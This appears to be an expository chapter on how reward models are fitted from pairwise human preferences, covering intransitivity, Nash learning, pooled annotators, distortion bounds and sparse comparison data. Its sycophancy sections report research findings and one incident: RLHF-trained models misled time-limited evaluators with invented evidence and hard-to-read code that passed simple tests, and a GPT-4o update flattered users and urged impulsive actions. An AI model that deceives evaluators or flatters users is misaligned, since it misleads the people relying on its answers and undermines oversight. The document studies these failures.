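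Liu and colleagues stress that DPO still assumes each response has a single utility and that a logistic function links these utilities to people's choices. If people's preferences do not fit on one scale, leaving out the reward model does not solve the problem.

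## Preferences that no single score can reproduce

Maximum likelihood fits scores to any set of comparisons, even one that no scores can reproduce. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what the fitted scores mean in that case.

### When scores exist

Pukdee and colleagues start from how often each ordered pair of responses, one chosen and the other rejected, appears in the data. For any pair, these frequencies give the odds that annotators choose $y$ over $y'$. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds are $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$, which equals $h(y)/h(y')$ with $h=e^r$. Conversely, if each response can be given a positive number $h(y)$ so that $h(y)/h(y')$ equals the odds for every pair, then $\log h$ is a score that reproduces every choice probability, and the preferences are called representable.

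To check whether scores can reproduce the preferences among three responses, we can multiply the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If scores can reproduce them, every $h$ cancels and the product is 1. The earlier worked fit had two sets of thirty choices that led to the same scores. In the first set, A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 70% and A beat C 90%, so the product is 4 × 2.33 × 0.11, or about 1.04. In the second set, the rates were 90%, 80% and 80%, so the product is 9 × 4 × 0.25 = 9, and no scores can reproduce those rates.

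That second set has no circular preference, since most people prefer A to both B and C, and B to C. But it breaks strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter rule that follows from the Bradley-Terry assumptions, because A beats C less often than it beats B. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that Thurstone's model implies the same rule, so replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise would not help.

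Pukdee and colleagues proved that a single score can reproduce the preferences if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the first source and its probability under the second. Suppose the chosen responses come from a strong model that writes A 60% of the time and B 30%, and the rejected ones come from a weak model that writes A 20% of the time and B 30%. The data contain "A chosen, B rejected" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the opposite with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap in score is log 3, about 1.1. A score fitted to such data measures which model probably wrote a response. It measures quality only to the extent that the responses the strong model writes more often than the weak one are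 better.

A single score can reproduce the preferences if the chosen and rejected responses are independent, but independence isn't necessary. Any preferences that a score can represent could have come from independent draws, though the actual data may have been generated differently. When annotators choose between two samples from the same policy, the chosen and rejected responses generally depend on each other, even if every choice follows Bradley-Terry. Dependence is therefore a warning sign of misspecification, not proof of it. Pukdee and colleagues raise this concern about pairs in which someone edited the rejected response to make the chosen one, because the rejected text then largely determines the chosen text. If the edited version is also automatically labeled the winner, its odds of winning are infinite, and no finite scores can match them.

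### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose people choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts probability $q$. The expected loss on this pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. Part of it is the unpredictability of the choice itself, which no model can remove. The rest is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is a KL divergence again, now between two probabilities for a single choice instead of between two policies. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore finds the scores that minimise

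$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\; D\big(p(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big),$$

where $w(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that go to that pair. These shares are the comparison distribution, and they do not depend on which response people choose. Pukdee and colleagues describe the result as a projection: the fit returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences.

If the preferences are representable, some scores bring every term to zero, and those scores are the best whatever the weights. Otherwise, any scores leave some error, and the weights determine how the best fit spreads it across pairs. The fit is more accurate on pairs that annotators see often than on rare ones.

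To test the theorem, Pukdee and colleagues invented true scores for 16 responses and used the Bradley-Terry model to generate choices from them. For a second dataset, they changed the probabilities within triples of responses, making A more likely to beat B, B more likely to beat C, and C more likely to beat A. Each response gained as many expected wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same. The table shows results averaged over five runs.

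| Comparisons | Error in scores: Bradley-Terry data | Error in scores: altered data | Error in probabilities: Bradley-Terry data | Error in probabilities: altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores converged equally well on both datasets, but the predicted probabilities stayed further from the true ones on the altered dataset. Part of the final gap of 0.066 is sampling error, which also remained on the Bradley-Terry data. The rest would persist even with unlimited comparisons.

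### How the choice of pairs picks a winner

In that experiment the weights were fixed and the alterations were balanced, but a smaller example shows what happens when the weights change. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. A group can have these preferences even if every member is consistent. This happens if a third of its members rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. One person can have them too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. If A, B and C rank in those three orders on accuracy, brevity and tone, somebody who picks the response that is better on two of the three attributes will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

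The odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so no scores fit. The table shows the maximum-likelihood scores under different comparison distributions, and the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ if the reference policy produces all three responses equally often.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Scores (A, B, C) | Optimal policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| All three, but C–A half as often | 0.34, 0.17, 0 | 39%, 33%, 28% |
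| A–B and B–C only | 1.39, 0.69, 0 | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| B–C and C–A only | 0, 1.39, 0.69 | 14%, 57%, 29% |
| C–A and A–B only | 0.69, 0, 1.39 | 29%, 14%, 57% |

When each pair is compared equally often, every response wins half its contests, so the scores are equal and the model predicts a 50% chance for each pair. A scores highest if the C–A pair is left out, and B does if the A–B pair is left out, even though people's preferences are the same in every row. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) notes more generally that removing comparisons that a candidate loses can make any candidate the final winner.

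When the comparison between A and C is missing from the data, the model reproduces the other two observed probabilities exactly, and the loss doesn't reveal a problem. But the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when 67% prefer C to A.

A milder imbalance can have a large effect if the drift penalty is weak. In the second row, A scores only a third of a point higher than C, but at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy writes A 82% of the time and C 3%.

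The fitted order can be wrong even when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose again that 90% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C, but annotators never compare B with C. Because A beats B more often than it beats C, the fit places C above B and predicts that 69% of people prefer C to B, when 80% actually prefer B.

### Rewards that depend on the sampling policy

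Developers usually sample both responses in a pair from a policy, so a pair's frequency depends on how often the policy produces each response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that the fitted reward model then matches each response's average win rate against the sampling policy. This is the unlimited-data version of the earlier rule that observed wins equal expected wins.

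They used this to prove that if the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gets even one pair wrong, some other sampling policy over the same responses leads to different gaps in reward. In the proof, they change how often the policy writes one response in the misjudged pair. This shifts the other response's true win rate by a different amount from its predicted win rate, so the old scores no longer satisfy the rule.

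Suppose a policy writes B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. It produces the C–A pair half as often as each of the other two pairs, as in the second row of the table. A gets the highest reward because it beats B, the response the policy writes most. If the developer trains on this reward until the policy mostly writes A, and then collects new comparisons, C will get the highest reward, and after another round B will. Repeated rounds can follow the cycle indefinitely, even though each reward model is fitted correctly to its own data.

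### Looking for a policy that wins its contests

Munos and colleagues propose to do without the score. They train a network that reads both responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this probability doesn't depend on how often annotators see the pair, provided they see it at all. The goal is then the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

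where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This policy does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent. If two players both use it, neither can gain by switching, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. That mixture wins half its contests against any opponent, whereas a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of them to one that always writes C.

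Even when scores fit human preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest average reward can lose to another policy in head-to-head comparisons. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, log 9 and log 2, and require the policy to write the first twice as often as the second. A two-to-one mixture of the first two has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing the third, but people prefer the third response to the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. This happens because a very high score on a minority of responses raises the average reward more than it raises the chance of being preferred.

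Nash learning does not always preserve variety. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, without ties or a drift penalty, the equilibrium is a single response whenever one response wins a majority against each of the others. The result depends much more on which response wins than on how many people disagree. In one of their examples, the policy produces only the winning response, although it takes just 51% to 53% of the votes in each contest.

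In practice, the policy being trained writes one response, and an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference policy writes another. The reward is the preference network's predicted probability that the policy's response wins, combined with the usual drift penalty. Munos and colleagues tried this on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best variant beat a conventional RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, but a variant trained only against the fixed reference policy won 15%. They stress that the experiment was a demonstration and not a fair contest, because the two methods relied on different learned models. Nash learning removes the assumption that preferences fit on one scale, but the preference network is still an estimate, and the policy can exploit pairs that the network gets wrong.

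### Scores with more than one dimension

Comparing every pair among $K$ responses takes on the order of $K^2$ evaluations, while a reward model needs only $K$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep the lower cost by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version response $i$ gets a point $(a_i,b_i)$ in the plane, and the log-odds that it beats response $j$ are

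$$s(i\succ j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, this reduces to $a_i-a_j$, the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses are instead equally spaced around a circle centred on the origin, each beats the next by the same margin, and the more general model reproduces the cycle exactly.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on four qualities. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. Those models were bound to score low, because any ordering of three responses gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong.

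Two dimensions are not always enough to represent preferences that contain a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) added a fourth response that beats all three members of a cycle, and the two-dimensional model failed to learn the cyclic part. In that model, a point beats only points on one side of the line through it and the origin. The three members of a cycle surround the origin, so no fourth point can beat all three. The paper's own model represents the transitive and cyclic parts separately, and it learned both.

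### How often preferences cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that cycles matter. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response a majority prefers, but even this is impossible if the majority preferences contain a cycle. In a simulation over all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a cycle. They also proved that when at least three annotators rank $n$ responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, even if some responses are moderately more popular than others.

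That theorem is less damaging to reward models than it appears. It assumes that annotators draw their rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, under which the choice probabilities for every pair follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A correct score therefore exists for the population from which the panel is drawn, and the cycles arise by chance in the majority votes of a small panel. A single cycle among thousands of responses would also not make the other scores useless.

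Most measured rates of intransitivity come from language models acting as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two public preference datasets. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles become rarer as capability rises, with a correlation of −0.67. Models that strongly favour options in a particular position are more prone to cycles, so some cycles reflect careless judging rather than circular values. Another explanation, from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), is that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, which form a cycle only when researchers pool the answers.

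There is less evidence of cycles in human preferences. Raheja and Pochhi state that these cycles occur but give no rate, and Munos and colleagues describe the question as a subject of longstanding research. Ordinary preference data can't settle it. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the responses they were shown, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Data in which each response appears in only one comparison can't reveal cycles either.

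### Whether a score is a usable approximation

Preferences can be partly cyclic and still have a sensible order. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows how to split pairwise data into a part that scores explain and a cyclic part that they can't. For the rates of 90%, 80% and 80%, a least-squares split of the log-odds gives score gaps of 1.46 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 2.12 for A over C, plus a cyclic part of 0.73 around the loop. Majorities would form a cycle only if the cyclic part exceeded the 2.12 gap between A and C. Singh and Davidov (2026) likewise note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a failed test of fit proves that a cyclic part exists, but the preferences are intransitive only if that part dominates. If most inconsistencies involve small groups of similar items, the order of items far apart can be trusted even though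 the order of close neighbours is unreliable.

The practical gains from dropping the single score have also been modest. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The benchmark tests each pair separately, so even the larger gain does not show that modeling cycles helped. After three rounds of training, policies trained with their preference model had higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four settings, according to a GPT-4-turbo judge. Their responses were also longer, and after a correction for length their win rates were lower in all four.

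The approximation is weakest near the top of the scale. Optimisation moves a policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which are often so close in quality that a small circular part of the preferences can outweigh their differences in score. The response ranked first may then depend on which pairs the annotators happened to see. These cycles do limited harm because many people like every candidate, so they do not explain why heavily optimised policies produce text that hardly anyone prefers.

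## Pooled annotators and annotators who misjudge

Reward models usually learn from many people's choices, and the standard likelihood ignores who made which choice. The fitted score can therefore mislead when people want different things, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It can also mislead when people agree but all make the same mistake, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

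### A mixture of logistic choosers

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A over response B by 2 points, and the other 40% value B over A by 4. The first group picks A with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88.1%, and the second with probability $\sigma(-4)$, or 1.8%. The share of pooled choices that go to A is

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.536.$$

The average utility is instead higher for B, since A's average advantage is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores A higher than B by 0.14, and more annotators from the same population would only make this estimate more precise. If the reference policy writes both responses equally often and the KL penalty coefficient is $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes A 81% of the time. With average utility as the reward, it would write A 2% of the time.

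The two differ because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. If the second group's gap grew from 4 points to 10, B's average advantage would grow from 0.4 to 2.8, but A's share of the choices would fall only from 53.6% to 52.8%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a general version for utilities that are linear in the features of a response, with normally distributed differences between the two responses' features. The fitted weights point in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' weights. Each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices, so someone who picks the same kind of response almost every time has almost no influence.

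With only two responses, a single gap in score can reproduce any pooled percentage. A third response shows that the mixture is not itself logistic. Fang and colleagues write the pooled probability for $H$ groups with shares $\omega_h$ and utilities $u^{(h)}$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h\, \sigma\big(u_i^{(h)} - u_j^{(h)}\big).$$

Suppose A and B differ only in technical detail, and A has two more units than B. Each unit is worth +1 to the larger group and −2 to the smaller one, which gives the same utilities as before. Response C lies halfway between A and B. When two responses differ by one unit, 48.6% of people pick the more detailed one, but when they differ by two units, 53.6% do. The majority therefore prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B. No single logistic scale can fit this cycle, because scoring B above C and C above A also puts B above A.

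### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

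The proof uses the rule that predicted wins equal observed wins. If A scores higher than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every other response, so A's predicted average win rate is higher, and its observed average must be higher too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count averages the percentile at which each person ranks a response among all the responses, rather than the utility each person assigns to it. Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. A percentile cannot exceed 100 however badly someone needs the information, so the reward model learns to favour responses that leave the grant out. Annotators can also manipulate the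 Borda count by marking down the strongest rival to their favourite response.

Changing the algorithm does not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from unlimited anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation also ranks responses by Borda count.

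All this is a failure only if average utility is the right target, which is debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The units are also a problem, because the smaller group's 4 points could mean that its members care more, or only that they choose more consistently. Calling B better on average means assuming that a point is worth the same to everybody.

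### How much average utility is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) accept average utility as the target and ask how far a method can fall short of it. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers a response worth $u$ to one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u-v))$, so a higher $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations, so the best possible value is 1.

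If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 at $\kappa=1$, 2.5 at $\kappa=5$ and 5.0 at $\kappa=10$. It may seem odd that more consistent annotators make the problem worse, but the noise is what carries information about intensity. People who never waver choose the same way whether they care a lot or a little.

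The proof constructs a population whose choices are uninformative. Suppose $\kappa=5$ and there are many responses, one of which is special. About 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, because the few people who almost always pick the special response balance the large majority who very slightly prefer the others. The special response has an average utility of 0.025, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from these choices.

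Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. With no restriction on drift, its distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, but for large $\kappa$ it can reach roughly $\kappa$, about twice the unavoidable amount. With a restriction on KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. In the example that shows this, most comparisons involve a response C that the reference policy almost never writes. The scores of the other two responses, A and B, then depend mainly on how each compares with C, and they end up in the wrong order. Because the policy can't move far enough to write C, it is limited to A and B, whose scores are the least reliable.

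That example depends on a large mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. Developers often sample the comparisons from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case. The exponential result is more relevant to projects that reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no opponent beats, achieves $D(\kappa)$ exactly, however often annotators see each pair, because the policy with the highest average utility is one of the opponents it must not lose to. But this is a worst-case guarantee, and Nash learning can still choose the response with the lower average utility. In the example with the 60% and the 40%, it would always write A, since most choices favour A. If each person's worse response counts as 0 and the smaller group's gap of 4 points as 1, A has an average utility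 of 0.3 and B of 0.4. The ratio of 1.33 is well within the bound of 2.1 for $\kappa=4$.

### Telling groups from noise

If developers could tell which annotators share preferences, they could fit a reward to each group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that they can't tell this when each person compares only one pair. Suppose half the population likes some property exactly as much as the other half dislikes it. Annotators then split evenly on every pair, however strong their feelings are, and the same data could come from people who are all indifferent.

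Asking each person to choose once among three responses can separate these cases. Suppose the responses have a low, medium and high amount of the property, and each step up adds 3 to the reward for half the population and subtracts 3 for the other half. Under the Plackett-Luce model, only 5% of people choose the medium response, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics that says such choices determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, and that the responses people see do not depend on their type.

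Developers can also infer types from pairs if each person judges many varied pairs, but the number required grows with the number of parameters in the reward. InstructGPT's developers lost information about types when they split their contractors' rankings into pairs.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users of three personality types, the second the exact opposite of the first. Each user made one choice. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate policy for each type. The table shows how often the best policy for each type predicted that type's choices.

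| Training data | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two responses | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three responses | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options improved the results for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but the results stayed far below those with known types. Identifiability concerns what unlimited data would determine, and a real dataset may be much too small to determine it.

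Before fitting groups, developers would want to know whether annotators have lasting disagreements or merely waver. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that people have no preference and the interface forces them to choose. They propose letting some annotators abstain, to measure how many have no preference, and asking some the same question twice, to measure how much of the disagreement is lasting. The second measure works because people from two camps contradict each other more often than they contradict themselves. In the 60–40 example, two annotators would disagree half the time, while one annotator asked twice would change their answer 14% of the time. The calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time, and the paper tests it only on synthetic data.

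### Distributions, groups and personal rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context by training the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on the combined data is not told which criterion an annotator used. In tests on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

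When the better of their two distributional models ranked responses by average score, it did worse than that, at 32.1%. Ranking them by a very pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each distribution, cut the rate to 13.4%. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The gain therefore came from caution about responses on which the labels conflict. The method treats the scores of two responses as independent draws, so it cannot represent cases where the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

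In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad and colleagues keep a single score but change how they fit it. Their estimator chooses scores that predict the direction of as many choices as possible, ignoring how lopsided the choices are. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility, and the method recovers the right order. In simulations with users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. A later summary of the paper also reports better predictions on real human feedback. But the 60–40 population isn't symmetric, and this estimator would favour A there too.

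Another reply is to give different groups different policies. If a chatbot could tell the two groups apart, it could write A for one and B for the other. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and evaluating on held-out ratings. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance, and if membership doesn't predict what people like, the worst-case bound of Gölz and colleagues applies again.

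Rewards tailored fully to one person remain difficult to model. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them. No reward model picked the right answer more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas, and models designed for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%. The test conditions were hard for these specialised models, some of which are designed for several queries per user but were given one. The general models did not see the user's profile in the main test, so their scores mostly reflect preferences that users share. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, which gave the models a clue unrelated to personal taste.

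### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that do not

So far each annotator has known what they want. Annotators also misjudge, and the effect depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose people press the wrong button in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, whatever the responses. A preference of $p$ then appears in the data as

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, a 90% preference appears as 82% in the labels, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. The majority in each pair stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores keep the order of the average utilities if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. Independent mistakes therefore increase the amount of data needed and compress the scale, but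 they do not favour any kind of response.

Mistakes that annotators share can make a reward model prefer the worse response. Suppose an accurate correction is better than a flattering agreement by 1 point, but flattery makes the agreement look 1.5 points better than it is. Annotators then pick the correction with probability $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%. A hundred comparisons estimate this percentage with a standard error of about 5 points, and ten thousand with one of about 0.5, so more data makes the reward model more likely to rank the flattering agreement higher. Taking a majority vote among five annotators, a common way to clean labels, reduces the correction's chance of winning to 28%. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a shared bias, since a strong one raises agreement.

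### Sycophancy in the labels

The best-studied shared mistake is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in the labels. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, for example in truthfulness, tone or agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these descriptions correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, and raised a response's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points when the other features were equal.

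The annotators also rewarded truthfulness, so the labels did not favour flattery regardless of accuracy. In a further experiment with 266 common misconceptions, people usually preferred a good correction to a well-written endorsement of the error, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. This suggests that some sycophantic labels arise because annotators miss an error, not because they want praise.

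In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how such failures affect what models learn. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions. After RLHF, the models convinced evaluators more often but did not solve more tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators tried.

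These results show that the size of annotators' shared error depends on which answers they judge. Their mistakes may be small on ordinary answers, but training shifts the policy toward the kinds of answers that people misjudge most.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it within three days. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

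The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI found this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

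The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Such a trial measures whether users like a model, so it cannot reveal a fault they like. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let qualitative concerns block a release even when these trials look good.

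*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled experiments in which 1,604 participants talked to a model about personal conflicts or read its advice. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

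## Errors from limited and uneven comparison data

Even if all annotators share one set of utilities and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, a reward model can still be badly wrong, because annotators see each response only a few times and some kinds of response hardly at all. More data shrinks these errors, but how fast depends heavily on which pairs the annotators compare.

### Scores without a limit

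If A beats B in all $m$ of their comparisons, the log-likelihood of the gap $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ is $m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. This keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. Statisticians call this separation, and it often happens in small samples. At a true gap of 1, where people prefer A 73% of the time, five comparisons all have the same winner 21% of the time. At a true gap of 3, A wins ten comparisons out of ten 62% of the time.

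Most pairs in preference data have only one label, so a pair on which people would split 60 to 40 is recorded as a 100% or 0% preference.

Separation can also occur when a reward model scores responses by their features. If some weights give the preferred response the higher score in every training pair, scaling up those weights always raises the likelihood. Such weights exist for any labels if the feature differences between paired responses are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096 features, so its last layer could generally fit 4,000 comparisons perfectly even if coin tosses decided the labels. Training the rest of the network too makes a perfect fit even easier.

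Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how uneven data can mislead a reward model, using an example with three responses. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, maximum likelihood estimates its reward as infinitely higher than A's. A drift penalty cannot help, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is infinite for every penalty strength $\beta$. The optimal policy therefore always writes C, provided the reference policy gives C any probability.

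A larger dataset does not always fix this error. Zhu and colleagues let the share of comparisons that involve C shrink as $1/n$, so that C appears once on average among $n$ comparisons. C appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets and wins its comparison in 27% of those, so roughly one dataset in ten contains the error, however large $n$ is. If C's share stayed fixed, the estimate would converge to the truth. A shrinking share often describes language better, because a larger collection of text also contains more kinds of response that appear only once.

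### What keeps scores finite

Many scores stay finite because the model uses the same parameters to score every response, and similar pairs receive conflicting labels. Suppose annotators label 100 different pairs once each, the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of the same feature, and the response with more of it wins 60 times. Fitting any one label alone would make the score gap infinite, but a single weight has to fit all 100 labels, and its maximum-likelihood value is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.4.

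Developers can also subtract a penalty on large scores, such as $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, from the log-likelihood. The table shows the effect of this penalty on the unlucky dataset in which C wins its only comparison and A beats B 731 times in 1,000. It also shows the result of stopping after one gradient step of size 0.002. All scores are shifted so that their average is zero.

| | A | B | C |
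|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Penalty with α = 0.1 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.49 |
| Penalty with α = 2 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 0.26 |
| One gradient step | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.00 |

With the weak penalty, C's score is finite but still the highest. A ranks first only when $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. The well-measured gap between A and B stays close to 1 under either penalty, because a thousand comparisons outweigh the penalty.

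A single gradient step also ranks A first. Zhu and colleagues proved that if all scores start equal, one step makes the gap between two responses' scores proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). A response that annotators saw once has at most one net win. This helps explain why developers commonly train reward models for only one pass through the data. However, ranking by net wins is also biased, because it places a response that won 60 of 100 comparisons above one that won all ten of its comparisons.

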